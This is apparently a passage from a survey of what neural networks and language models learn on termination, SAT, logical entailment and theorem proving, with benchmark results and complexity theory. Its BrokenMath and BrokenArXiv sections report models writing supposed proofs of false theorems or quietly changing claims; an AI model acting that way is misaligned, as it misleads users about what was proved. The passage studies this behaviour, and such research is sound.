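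Alon and David tested their networks for C programs on 249 small programs from SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verification tools, and on 150 from another competition. The labels for these programs did not depend on a timeout. The main measure was the AUC, the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen terminating program and a randomly chosen nonterminating one in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. The version with attention reached 0.93 on the SV-COMP programs and 0.91 on the others.

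The networks thus learned something from generated programs with imperfect labels that carried over to programs people wrote. But the SV-COMP programs averaged only about 1.5 loops each, and the generator used the same vocabulary as the test programs. The networks were not trained on recursive programs. Alon and David compared their method only with networks that read a program as a sequence. The best of these scored 0.88 on Python programs, while the attention version of their method scored 0.96. They did not test a simple rule about loop conditions, which might have done nearly as well.

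### Language models and verification tools

Language models approach the problem differently because they can write out their reasoning before answering. In *CWM*, Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) trained a model partly on line-by-line records of Python programs running. In a comparison of smaller models, adding these records to the training data raised accuracy at predicting a function's output from 44.6% to 73.9%.

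Copet and colleagues expected termination to be difficult to predict, but models did better than expected on HaltEval, the team's preliminary test of C programs translated into Python. The programs were a simplified subset of existing benchmarks, so the test did not measure how models would do on the full set.

*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) ran that larger test, giving five language models all 2,328 C programs from the termination category of SV-COMP 2025. Of these programs, 65.6% terminate on every input, and the rest run forever on at least one. The median program is about 6,000 tokens (word fragments) long, and some are much longer.

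Sultan and colleagues used the competition's scoring, which punishes mistakes heavily:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "terminates" | +2 |
| Correct "does not terminate" with a valid witness | +1 |
| Correct "does not terminate" without a valid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrong "does not terminate" | −16 |
| Wrong "terminates" | −32 |

Under these rules, answering "terminates" raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 94% likely to be right. The final score also weights four categories of program equally, so each of the 34 programs in the smallest category counts about 50 times as much as one in the largest.

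Sultan and colleagues collected 20 answers per program from each model. They scored single answers and also a stricter procedure, which drew ten of the answers and returned "unknown" unless all the definite verdicts among them agreed. (Agreement can also serve as a way to detect errors when nobody knows the answer.)

| Model | Score with one answer | Score when ten must agree | Share without agreement |
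|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 8% |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 30% |

The best verification tools in the 2025 competition were PROTON with 3,685 points, UAutomizer with 3,334 and AProVE with 2,219, out of a possible 4,079. With the agreement rule, GPT-5 and Claude would have finished just behind PROTON. The comparison is inexact because the tools ran under fixed limits on time and memory, while the models used far more expensive hardware and answered many times.

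GPT-4o was the only model that did not reason at length before answering, and it did far worse than the others. Much of the gain from voting came from withholding answers. Qwen3's score rose by 2,670 points because the voting rule changed many heavily penalized mistakes to "unknown", even though it also discarded correct answers.

### Correct verdicts without valid witnesses

A model that answered "does not terminate" also had to supply a witness, a graph that certifies the answer. Its nodes are points in a run of the program, its edges are lines of code, and it must contain a cycle that the program can follow forever. UAutomizer, which can both find and check witnesses, then tested whether the program could do so.

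Only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct "does not terminate" verdicts came with a witness that passed validation. The figure was 40.7% for Claude and between 25% and 31% for the other three models. Formatting errors explain little of this, since GPT-5 made none. The competition itself accepts a witness if any of several checkers does, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

One explanation is that the models understood why the programs run forever but could not express it as a graph. Another is that they recognized what a nonterminating program usually looks like without finding an actual infinite run. To make the task simpler, Sultan and colleagues asked for a precondition instead, meaning a logical formula that describes exactly which inputs make the program run forever. Consider this loop:

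```
while (i < 0) {
    if (i != -5) i = i + 1;
}
```

If i starts at −3, it increases to 0 and the loop ends. If it starts at −8, it increases to −5 and stays there. The correct precondition is therefore i ≤ −5. CWM gave this answer, but the witness it produced for the same program was invalid. The witness's cycle included the line that adds 1 to i, which the program cannot repeat forever.

On another program, CWM made the opposite mistake. The loop runs while i is between −5 and 5 inclusive and moves i one step closer to 0 each time, so every starting value in that range ends in an infinite loop at 0. CWM's graph correctly showed the loop at 0, but its precondition was i = 0, which leaves out the other ten starting values.

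The precondition test used 40 short nonterminating programs with at most two unknown inputs. Human annotators wrote the correct formula for the inputs that make each program run forever, and the theorem prover Z3 checked whether a model's formula was equivalent. Claude's first answer was right 87% of the time, compared with 80% for witness graphs on the same programs. On another 40 programs with products or squares of variables, it gave the right precondition 77% of the time. In most of its mistakes there, it ignored a condition before the loop or described only some of the inputs that make the program run forever.

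The change of format thus accounts for about seven percentage points on these programs. The larger difference is between 80% valid graphs on short programs and 41% on the full set, where the programs are longer and more complicated. The results suggest that models often find the infinite run in a short program, but they are much less informative about long ones. The precondition prompt also told the models in advance that the program could run forever.

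The programs that GPT-5 wrongly called terminating were also longer, averaging 13,492 tokens, compared with 4,422 for those it correctly called terminating. It failed on 15% of programs with several threads, which run parts of their code at the same time, mostly by calling terminating programs nonterminating. It made almost no mistakes on ordinary loops, arrays and recursion, and failed on only 1.3% of "product lines", a group of related programs that makes up about a quarter of the benchmark.

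### Reasoning or recall?

The benchmark and its labels are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Sultan and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the scores. They point out that the preconditions were not available online, that accuracy falls with length, that GPT-4o did badly, and that renaming functions and variables made no difference.

The evidence from renaming is weaker than it seems, because that test used HaltEval and not the 2,328 SV-COMP programs. A model that had memorized some of the labels might also do worse on long programs. One would also expect a model that had memorized a label, but not the reason for it, to give a correct verdict with an invalid witness.

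Researchers could test the models better by rewriting the programs without changing their behavior, altering them specifically to mislead the models, or generating new ones. Sultan and colleagues left a systematic evaluation of all three to future work. They say their results describe how models behave on this kind of program and are not definitive evidence of general reasoning about what programs do.

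The benchmark also leaves out programs whose termination nobody has been able to settle, because each program needs an expected verdict. A program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, for example, would have no label. This selection may help explain why language models come close to the best tools on an undecidable problem while, as Sultan and colleagues note, they still trail conventional solvers on SAT. They suggest that many SAT benchmarks consist of artificial instances, whereas the termination benchmark grew out of user contributions and was not designed to be adversarial.

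### Evidence for "terminates"

In the SV-COMP study, a model had to justify "does not terminate" but not "terminates", the answer that earned the most points. A common way to prove termination is with a ranking function, which assigns a number to each state of the program. The number must fall in every round of the loop, by at least 1 if it is a whole number, and it must not be negative when a round begins. It cannot keep falling forever, so the loop must end.

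Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, give an example in which no simple formula works:

```
while (x > 0) {
    x = x - y;
    y = y + 1;
}
```

If x starts at 5 and y at −2, x rises before it falls, taking the values 7, 8, 8, 7, 5, 2 and −2. No ranking function of the form ax + by + c exists for this loop, but two functions used one after the other are enough. While y is zero or negative, −y falls by 1 each round. Once y is positive, x falls each round until the loop ends.

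The RAINFALL system prompts a language model to add a ranking function to a program as extra lines of code. Ordinary software then checks that the model has left the original program unchanged, that the added lines state all the required conditions, and that these conditions always hold. If a check fails, RAINFALL prompts the model again with a description of the problem. On 358 terminating programs, RAINFALL with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash found verified ranking functions for 333, or 93%. PROTON 2.1, which won the termination category of SV-COMP 2026, solved 311, and the two methods together solved 346.

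PROTON 2.1 also contains a small language model, with a billion weights, that its developers trained to suggest ranking functions. Without that training, the model failed even on trivial programs. So by 2026 the best tool in the competition combined a learned heuristic with conventional checks.

These results concern a narrower task than the one in the SV-COMP study. All 358 programs terminate, and RAINFALL handles programs with a single loop. It returns "unknown" when it finds no proof, and there is no computable limit on how long a termination proof may need to be. Within these limits, what the model has learned matters much less, because a bad suggestion only wastes time, as with the networks that guide SAT solvers.

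### Reading a learned rule from its errors

It is unclear exactly what procedure the graph networks and language models follow. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) studied a smaller problem for which the procedure can be worked out almost completely. The problem comes from the Collatz sequence, which replaces an even number n with n/2 and an odd number n with (3n + 1)/2. According to the Collatz conjecture, every positive whole number eventually leads to 1.

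Their networks did not have to predict whether a number reaches 1. The target was a "long step", which starts from an odd number. It applies the rule for odd numbers until the result is even, then halves until the result is odd again. A program for this has two loops. If the first runs k times and the second k′ times, the result is

$$\kappa(n)=\frac{(3/2)^k(n+1)-1}{2^{k'}}.$$

For example, 19 goes to 29 and then 44, so k = 2. Halving gives 22 and then 11, so k′ = 2 as well. The formula gives the same result, (9/4 · 20 − 1)/4 = 44/4 = 11.

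The last binary digits of the number determine both loop lengths. The number of ones at the right-hand end is k, and a few more digits determine k′. For example, 19 is 10011 in binary, and every number whose binary form ends in these five digits has k = 2 and k′ = 2.

Charton and Narayanan trained small transformers on about 300 million examples with odd numbers up to $10^{12}$. They wrote the numbers in every base from 2 to 57 and trained a separate network for each base. The best networks, such as those for bases 24 and 32, were right 99.7% of the time. The network for base 11 reached only 37%, and the one for base 3 reached 25%.

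All the networks improved in sudden jumps between the same levels of accuracy, such as 25%, 37%, 56% and 71%. At each jump, a network learned one or more new pairs of loop lengths and became almost perfect on every number with those lengths. On the pairs it had not learned yet, it was nearly always wrong. The order was the same in every base:

| Pairs (k, k′) learned at this level | Share of odd numbers added | Total accuracy |
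|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 25% | 25% |
| (2, 1) | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| (1, 2) and (3, 1) | 18.75% | 56.25% |
| (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 1) | 15.6% | 71.9% |

The pair (k, k′) occurs in a share $2^{-(k+k')}$ of odd numbers, so broadly the networks learned common pairs before rare ones.

Their errors were just as regular. The base-11 network had learned the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 1). By the rule that describes its errors, it would handle the first loop for 19 correctly and reach 44, but then halve only once and answer 22. In most of the odd bases, around 70% of all errors were, like this one, the correct answer multiplied by a power of two. When the first loop was longer than any the network had learned, it usually answered as if the loop had stopped at the longest length it knew. Altogether, more than 90% of errors came from correct arithmetic with the wrong loop length. Charton and Narayanan inferred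 this from the networks' answers, without examining their weights.

Even the best networks learned only a limited set of lengths. The base-24 network made just 243 errors on 100,000 numbers, but it was wrong on every number with k of 11 or more. Only about one odd number in 1,024 is of this kind, but multiplying any whole number by 2,048 and subtracting 1 produces one. The network, despite its 99.7% accuracy, would probably score close to zero on a test made up only of these numbers.

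In odd bases, predicting only the two loop lengths was harder for networks than doing the arithmetic as well. Networks trained only on the loop lengths always answered (1, 1), and their accuracy stayed at 25%. Charton and Narayanan suggest that this answer is hard to improve on gradually, because at least one of its two numbers is right 75% of the time.

Training on more examples with long loops did not solve the problem either. When all values of k from 1 to 16 were equally common in training, the odd-base networks scored close to zero on ordinary test numbers. Most even-base networks also did worse, though the base-24 network improved slightly, to about 100%. The odd-base networks seem to need many easy cases before they can learn any harder ones.

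The experiment shows that a network can learn what happens inside a loop without learning when the loop ends. The same failure could also cause errors in predicting termination, but the evidence is indirect because Charton and Narayanan's networks answered without writing out intermediate steps, while most of the language models in the SV-COMP study reasoned at length.

The long step also involves no undecidability. Both of its loops always end, and a short program computes the answer almost instantly, so the networks never had to recognize an infinite loop. Training a network on the Collatz conjecture itself would not help. Every starting number up to $2^{71}$ is known to reach 1, so all the labels would be "yes", and a network that always answered "yes" would score perfectly whether or not the conjecture is true.

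## What do networks learn from logical entailment and theorem validity?

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. No algorithm can decide every case of entailment in first-order logic, but in some restricted languages a short calculation can. Even in those languages, a network can score close to 100% without learning the calculation.

### An easy logic

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduces a family of puzzles called SimpleLogic. Each puzzle lists some facts, such as "Alice is kind" and "Alice is tired", and some rules, such as "if kind, then calm" and "if calm and tired, then quiet". The task is to decide whether a given adjective, such as "quiet", follows from the facts and rules.

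A simple method called forward chaining always finds the answer. It starts with a list of the facts, adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are all on the list, and repeats until nothing new appears. In the example, the first round adds "calm" and the second adds "quiet", so the answer is yes and the puzzle has a depth of two. No puzzle has more than 30 adjectives, so the method never needs more than 30 rounds.

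The network was BERT-base, a 12-layer transformer from 2018. Zhang and colleagues first showed that it is large enough for the task by setting its weights by hand. In their construction, the first layer reads the text and later layers each carry out one round of forward chaining. This network solves every puzzle of depth up to ten.

They then trained BERT in the usual way on puzzles with depths from zero to six, using two samplers. Rule-Priority (RP) picks random facts and rules and works out the answer. Label-Priority (LP) first decides at random which adjectives are true, then picks facts and rules that fit. Both can produce every puzzle in SimpleLogic, so neither has the gap in coverage that a fast generator for an NP-hard problem must have. A third sampler, LP*, is a slight variant of LP that tends to allow more proofs of the same conclusion.

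| Training data | Test data | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP | RP | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| RP | LP | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| LP | LP | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| LP | RP | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| RP and LP | RP and LP | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| RP and LP | LP* | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

Forward chaining would score 100% in every row, because the correct answer does not depend on the sampler. The trained networks came close only on puzzles from the sampler they were trained on. Training on both samplers still left accuracy barely above chance on the deepest LP* puzzles.

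### Counting the rules

The number of rules is one feature that helps to predict the answer. Logical entailment is monotonic, so adding a fact or a rule never invalidates a proof. With the same adjectives and facts, a puzzle with more rules therefore offers more ways to reach any given conclusion. The answer is "yes" for 49.9% of RP puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80 rules.

To test whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues filtered the RP puzzles until "yes" and "no" were equally common at every number of rules up to 80. At depth six, the network trained on ordinary RP data scored 95.5% on ordinary puzzles and 88.3% on filtered ones. Zhang and colleagues write that only reliance on the number of rules can explain such a drop. But the filtered puzzles may also be somewhat harder, since a network trained on them scored 94.4% on filtered puzzles and 97.0% on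 ordinary ones. This difference in difficulty would account for perhaps 2.6 of the 7.2 points.

The filtered training data also helped on LP puzzles, raising accuracy at depth six from 57.3% to 68.1%. This is still far below the 99.0% of the network trained on LP, so the number of rules was only part of the problem. The number of facts and the average length of the rules also help predict the answer. Rule length matters because a rule with three conditions applies less often than a rule with one.

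Removing several such features at once quickly becomes expensive. Suppose that a share p of the puzzles in some group have the answer "yes", with p above ½. To make the group half "no" without shrinking it, one must generate

$$k=\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

times as many puzzles and throw most of the "yes" ones away. Among RP puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% have the answer "yes", so k is about 5.5. If the average rule length is also between 2.65 and 2.75, the share is 97.5% and k is 20. With exactly 58 rules as well, the share is 99.1% and k is about 56. Other combinations may be more lopsided still, and nobody can list every feature that a network might use.

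Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all these features jointly is infeasible. Their calculation assumes that puzzles are generated at random and the unwanted ones discarded, but pairing puzzles can take much less computation. Each pair would ask two questions about the same facts and rules, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". Both puzzles would then have the same number of facts, number of rules and average rule length, and no method that ignores the question could exceed 50% accuracy. Pairing would not remove features that involve the question, such as how many rules lead to the adjective it asks about.

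### A failure without intractability

The network trained on SimpleLogic fails off-distribution even though the target takes a short calculation, the network is large enough to perform it, and the training data can include any puzzle. Training found a different function because that function fits the training distribution almost as well. So when a network trained on an intractable target, such as SAT or halting, fails off-distribution, intractability need not be the reason, and an easier target might not help.

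BERT-base is tiny by current standards, and it had to answer without writing out any steps. Zhang and colleagues expect their conclusion to extend to other networks but tested only this one. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro, 2025) reports a related failure in T5-large, a transformer with about 700 million weights. The task was to decide whether a set of sentences like "every artist is a beekeeper" and "some beekeeper is not a carpenter" can all be true together, which is also an easy problem. T5 was right 88.3% of the time on problems of the size it trained on, which had 6 to 16 different nouns. Its accuracy fell to 75.0% with up to 20 nouns and to 71.3% with more.

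### Entailment between formulas

In full propositional logic, which has "and", "or" and "not" but no "for every", entailment is as hard as proving that a formula is unsatisfiable. Formula A entails formula B exactly when no assignment makes A true and B false. Any assignment that does so is a counterexample, which is a certificate for a "no" answer.

Evans, Saxton and colleagues (*Can Neural Networks Understand Logical Entailment?*, 2018) used a form of pairing to remove shortcuts. They searched for four formulas such that A₁ entails B₁ and A₂ entails B₂, but A₁ does not entail B₂ and A₂ does not entail B₁. For example, p entails "p or q", and "neither p nor q" entails "not q", but swapping the conclusions makes both entailments false. Each formula then appears once in a true entailment and once in a false one, so a network that uses only one formula of the pair cannot exceed 50% accuracy.

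On this data, a network that ignored the order of the symbols scored 57.1%, and a transformer scored 56.8%. The best standard design, which follows the grammatical structure of each formula, scored 77.8%. Evans and colleagues built a network called PossibleWorldNet, which scored about 99%, and about 97% on a harder test set with longer formulas.

To decide whether formula A entails formula B, PossibleWorldNet draws up to 256 lists of random numbers, called worlds. In each world it computes vectors for A and B, working up from the variables through the connectives, and estimates whether B holds if A does. It multiplies these estimates, so one clear counterexample is enough for a "no". The designers built the definition of entailment into the network, but the network had to learn from the labels how to turn random numbers into something like truth values.

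The network's procedure resembles a simple heuristic of trying some random assignments and answering "yes" if none is a counterexample. Evans and colleagues estimated that 256 random assignments would find a counterexample in 97.2% of cases on the harder test set, which is close to the network's own accuracy. The similarity also suggests that the network should fail when counterexamples are rare. For example, "all of $p_1$ to $p_{20}$ are true" does not entail q, but only one assignment in about two million is a counterexample, so 256 random ones would almost certainly miss it. On a test set whose formulas had more than 800,000 possible assignments on average, the network's accuracy was 73.4%.

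As with NeuroSAT, the network's default answer is the one that has no short certificate.

### Harder sentences

Puzzles written in English can also be easier than they look. RuleTaker is a collection of puzzles with facts and rules about imaginary characters. Its language can express NP-complete problems, but *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (Richardson and Sabharwal, 2021) found that the theorem prover Z3 could solve at least half of the puzzles without guessing any values. Richardson and Sabharwal made a harder set by translating random formulas from near the satisfiability threshold into the same style. Two networks trained on RuleTaker scored 97.5% and 98.7% on its test set, but 57.7% and 59.6% on the harder one.

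Training on hard problems raised scores on both hard and easy tests. Richardson and Sabharwal trained three copies of T5 on ten-variable problems, sampling the problems differently for each copy. The copy trained on problems near the threshold scored 86.4% on hard tests and 92.4% on easy ones, while the copy trained on problems from the easy extremes scored 77.1% and 88.4%. The copy trained on problems from the whole range did hardly better than the one trained only on easy problems.

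Even with the better training data, the network did not learn a general method. A network trained on problems near the threshold with 5 to 12 variables scored 88.5% on hard problems with 12 variables, 72.7% with 30 and 51.8% with 50. All of these problems are trivial to small by solver standards.

Madusanka and colleagues asked whether accuracy depends on a problem's complexity class. They sampled problems from five fragments of English, near the point where half of the problems are satisfiable, and labeled them with Z3. The table includes EXPTIME-complete problems, which provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, and NEXPTIME-complete problems, which are at least as hard.

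| Example sentence | Complexity | T5 trained on this fragment | T5 trained on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every artist is a beekeeper | In P | 88.3% | 86.7% |
| Every artist who is not a musician is a writer | NP-complete | 80.7% | 85.0% |
| Every carpenter admires some writer | EXPTIME-complete | 79.5% | 83.7% |
| Every carpenter who admires some writer is an electrician | EXPTIME-complete | 75.1% | 83.3% |
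| Some artist hates no beekeeper who admires him | NEXPTIME-complete | 70.1% | 82.2% |

Networks trained on a single fragment did worse as the fragment's complexity increased. Madusanka and colleagues attribute this partly to complexity, but the individual results fit that explanation poorly. Networks scored only about one point lower on an EXPTIME-complete fragment than on an NP-complete one, while scores on two fragments in the same class differed by more than four points. Training on all five fragments together, with the same number of examples from each, reduced the gap between the easiest and the hardest from 18 points to less than 5.

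A complexity class describes how difficulty grows with size, and these problems contained at most 16 different nouns and verbs. At that size, sentence length and the amount of training data may matter more than the complexity class. Madusanka and colleagues say that the gains from mixed training raise doubts about how difficult their problems are.

### Correct answers that differ from the generator's

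In *Teaching Temporal Logics to Neural Networks*, Hahn, Kreber and colleagues (2020) trained a transformer to produce a certificate, whereas the networks described so far only had to answer yes or no. Their problems came from linear-time temporal logic, a language engineers use to specify how a system should behave over time. A typical formula requires that every request eventually be granted. The network had to write a trace, or sequence of states, that satisfies the formula. The trace is infinite but eventually repeats, so a finite description is enough.

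A conventional tool called spot generated the labels, giving one correct trace for each of about 1.7 million formulas, though most formulas have many correct traces. On new formulas, 96.8% of the transformer's traces were correct but only 69.1% matched spot's, so more than a quarter were correct traces that spot would not have given. The transformer also wrote correct traces for 83% of 5,704 formulas that spot could not solve within a minute.

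Hahn and colleagues conclude that the network learned what the formulas mean rather than how spot behaves. The results do show that it was not simply copying spot. But if a formula has many solutions, a rough heuristic can produce one, which may differ from the one in the training data. If spot times out on a formula, that does not prove its solutions are rare, because spot builds a description of all the traces that satisfy a formula before it picks one.

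Formulas with fewer solutions are a stricter test. Hahn and colleagues trained another transformer on SAT formulas from NeuroSAT's generator that were one clause short of being unsatisfiable. It found a satisfying assignment for 65.1% of them and gave the same assignment as the solver for 56.6%.

The transformers also failed on most formulas that came from a different source than their training data. The main training set combined patterns that engineers use in practice, and a second set contained random formulas of similar size. A network trained on the patterns solved 38.5% of the random formulas, and one trained on random formulas solved 24.7% of the patterns. Although these networks learned to produce solutions that the generator would not have produced, their performance still depended on which problems it generated for training.

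### What a theorem prover's value estimate predicts

A checker can confirm any complete proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but finding a proof is difficult. A neural theorem prover usually has one network, or part of a network, that proposes the next step and another that estimates how promising each unfinished goal is. The prover uses this value estimate to decide which goals to work on first.

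The training labels for value estimates typically come from the prover's own searches. A goal counts as a success if the prover proved it and as a failure if it was still open when time ran out. (Some systems predict the number of remaining steps instead.) Training therefore pushes the estimate toward the probability that this prover will find a proof with this amount of computation. This differs from whether the goal is true, just as halting within a million steps differs from halting at all.

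A low estimate may mean that a goal is false or that it is true but too hard for the prover. Current models fail to prove many true theorems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes MathArena, a regularly updated set of mathematics tests. One test requires Lean proofs of 53 results from recent papers. Claude Opus 5.5 proved 47.2% of them and GPT-6.1 Sol proved 35.8%. A perfect predictor of GPT-6.1 Sol's success would therefore assign low values to almost two thirds of these theorems, although they are all true.

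A prover can also search for a proof of the negation, which gives it some reliable "false" labels. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system with a computable list of axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some statements with neither a proof nor a disproof. These limits on the labels do little harm within a search, because a proof counts only if the checker accepts it. They would matter if someone read the network's estimate as the probability that a conjecture is true.

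### Asking for proofs of false theorems

No automatic checker verifies the proofs that language models write in ordinary English. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) tested what models do when asked to prove a false theorem. They took problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and had GPT-5-mini use the official solutions to make each one false but still plausible. For example, "prove that the polynomial has a nonreal root" became "prove that the polynomial has no nonreal root". After an International Mathematical Olympiad medalist reviewed the altered problems, 501 remained.

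The table shows how often models tried to prove the false statement without identifying the flaw. The last two columns cover only problems that require a proof, split by whether the model could solve the original version.

| Model | All problems | Original solved | Original not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.5% | 20.8% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.1% | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Grok 4 | 43.0% | 41.0% | 44.8% |
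| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.1% | 57.3% | 70.5% |

Most models made this mistake more often on problems they could not solve. They may have been using the wording of the request as a feature. In textbooks and competitions, nearly every statement that follows "prove that" is true, so assuming the statement is true works very well on ordinary problems, but it is always wrong in BrokenMath.

Another experiment fits this explanation. Qwen3-4B, a small model, had tried to prove 55.5% of the false theorems. When Petrov and colleagues asked it to prove the negations of those theorems instead, it tried 97.7% of the time. They take this as evidence that the instruction determines which side the model argues for. The experiment does not show that the model could tell which side was true.

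Telling models to check the statement first helped, lowering DeepSeek-V3.1's rate by 34 points. Further training on good responses to altered problems lowered Qwen3-4B's rate only from 55.5% to 50.9%. Selecting answers by the models' own confidence also helped little. When Petrov and colleagues drew 16 answers per problem and kept the one with the highest or the lowest stated confidence, the largest improvement was 6.4 points, for one of two models.

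Newer models do much better. MathArena includes a test called BrokenArXiv, which since August 2026 has used claims that recent research papers refuted, such as disproved conjectures. The model's instructions are to try to prove the claim. It gets three points for stating that the claim is false, two for admitting that it has no complete proof or has changed the claim, one for changing the claim without saying so, and none for a supposed proof. The scores are percentages of the maximum:

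| Model | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 86.3% | 82.7% | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.4% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.3% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.2% | 49.7% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 46.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% |

A model that always said it could not find a proof would score 66.7%, higher than three of these five models. Mathematical skill alone does not prevent the error. On MathArena's October questions with a definite final answer, Gemini 4 Argon answered 83.0% correctly and Kimi K3.1 Pro 45.7%, yet Kimi did better on the false claims.

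GPT-6 Astra was honest about its proofs, never claiming to have proved any of the August claims in 168 responses. It identified the claim as false in 77 responses. In the other 91, it said it could not prove the claim but did not settle whether it was true.

BrokenArXiv also contains no true claims, so a model that called everything false would get a perfect score. *Euston* (2026), which studies how to train models out of this behavior, points out that rewarding the answer "false" on such data encourages that shortcut. It instead trains on matched pairs of true and false statements and tests on an equal mix, where giving the same answer every time scores 50%. It also tests each trained model on a mathematics competition and counts the training run as a failure if the model has become worse at solving ordinary problems.

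## Does step-by-step reasoning remove the limits?

A network that answers immediately does the same amount of arithmetic for an easy formula as for a hard one of the same length. A language model can do more arithmetic by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. It runs the whole network once for each token it writes, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning take about 10,000 extra runs. The text also serves as memory, because later steps can use earlier results. Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought before answering.

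### What the extra steps add

Without written steps, a transformer can do many computations in parallel but only a few in sequence, because it has a fixed number of layers and each layer handles all positions at once. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much a given number of written steps adds to what a transformer can compute. The table combines its results with later ones from a survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026). All the results are for slightly idealized transformers.

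| Steps written for an input of length n | What a transformer can decide |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can |

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with "and", "or", "not" and majority gates. Theorists believe it excludes many easy problems, such as 2-SAT and checking whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets. Nobody has proved this, or even that TC⁰ differs from P.

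In the proof for polynomially many steps, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, generating one token for each machine step. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it writes and the direction its head moves. The transformer has no tape, but it can reconstruct the symbol under the head from the preceding tokens. It adds up the recorded moves to find the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads off the symbol the machine wrote then.

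The same kind of accounting gives an upper limit. To write each token, the network looks back over at most n + t earlier ones, so t tokens take roughly (n + t)² operations. Merrill and Sabharwal summarize both directions as

$$\mathrm{TIME}(t)\subseteq\mathrm{CoT}(t)\subseteq\widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t^2+n^2).$$

TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) is the set a transformer can solve with t written steps. The tilde means that logarithmic factors are ignored. If t is a fixed power of n, the right-hand side is still polynomial, so a transformer cannot solve 3-SAT with polynomially many written steps unless P = NP.

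*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that if each input length may have its own network, T steps are enough to simulate any circuit with T gates. Showing that such networks can't solve 3-SAT in polynomially many steps then requires the stronger assumption that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-size circuits.

A transformer can decide 3-SAT if it is allowed exponentially many steps. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) cites a 2025 construction by Pan and colleagues in which a transformer does this by writing out a search with backtracking. But listing every assignment of 75 variables, at one token per assignment and 100 tokens a second, would take about 12 trillion years. Backtracking skips most of these assignments, but no known method keeps the number of steps polynomial on every formula.

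Unlimited steps do not solve the halting problem either, since they only give the transformer the power of a Turing machine.

A network can also reason in steps without putting them into words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses transformers that feed their internal vectors back through the same layers, as NeuroSAT does when it runs for extra rounds. Such networks can match a chain of thought using as many iterations as the chain has steps. The argument about P and NP applies to them too, because it depends only on the number of operations.

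### From possible to reliable

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them, and they assume that every step is correct. If each step is instead right with probability 0.999 and one mistake ruins the answer, a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and a chain of 10,000 steps succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts. A model can do better if it detects and corrects its mistakes.

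*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar decline in reasoning models on tasks that have an efficient procedure, so intractability is not the cause. The number of correct answers falls exponentially as instances grow, while the length of correct responses grows as a power of instance size.

### Accuracy near the threshold

In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) tested language models on random 3-SAT formulas with at most ten variables and clause densities from 1 to 11. They presented many of the formulas as menus. Each variable was a dish, and each clause was a guest who would be satisfied if the group ordered a dish they liked or left out one they disliked. The model had to find an order that satisfied every guest or report that none existed.

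GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well at low and high densities, but their accuracy dropped to about 10% near the threshold. A model that made rough guesses at low densities and always answered "no solution" at high ones would produce the same curve. The models also did better on formulas with a larger share of satisfying assignments, as one would expect from guessing.

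DeepSeek R1 was more accurate near the threshold than the other models were in the easy regions, and its accuracy did not depend on how many solutions a formula had. It was also nearly perfect on 2-SAT, where the others did worse around the threshold at a density of 1. DeepSeek built this reasoning model from V3, so Hazra and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may explain the difference. The models that reasoned at length also did far better than GPT-4o on program termination.

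Hazra and colleagues also read R1's reasoning and found recognizable search methods. R1 set a variable, worked out which other values that forced, and went back to an earlier choice when it reached a contradiction, whereas GPT-4o made greedy choices and never went back. R1's output also grew with the size of the input, while the other models' output stayed about the same length. The researchers conclude that R1 shows signs of having learned the underlying reasoning.

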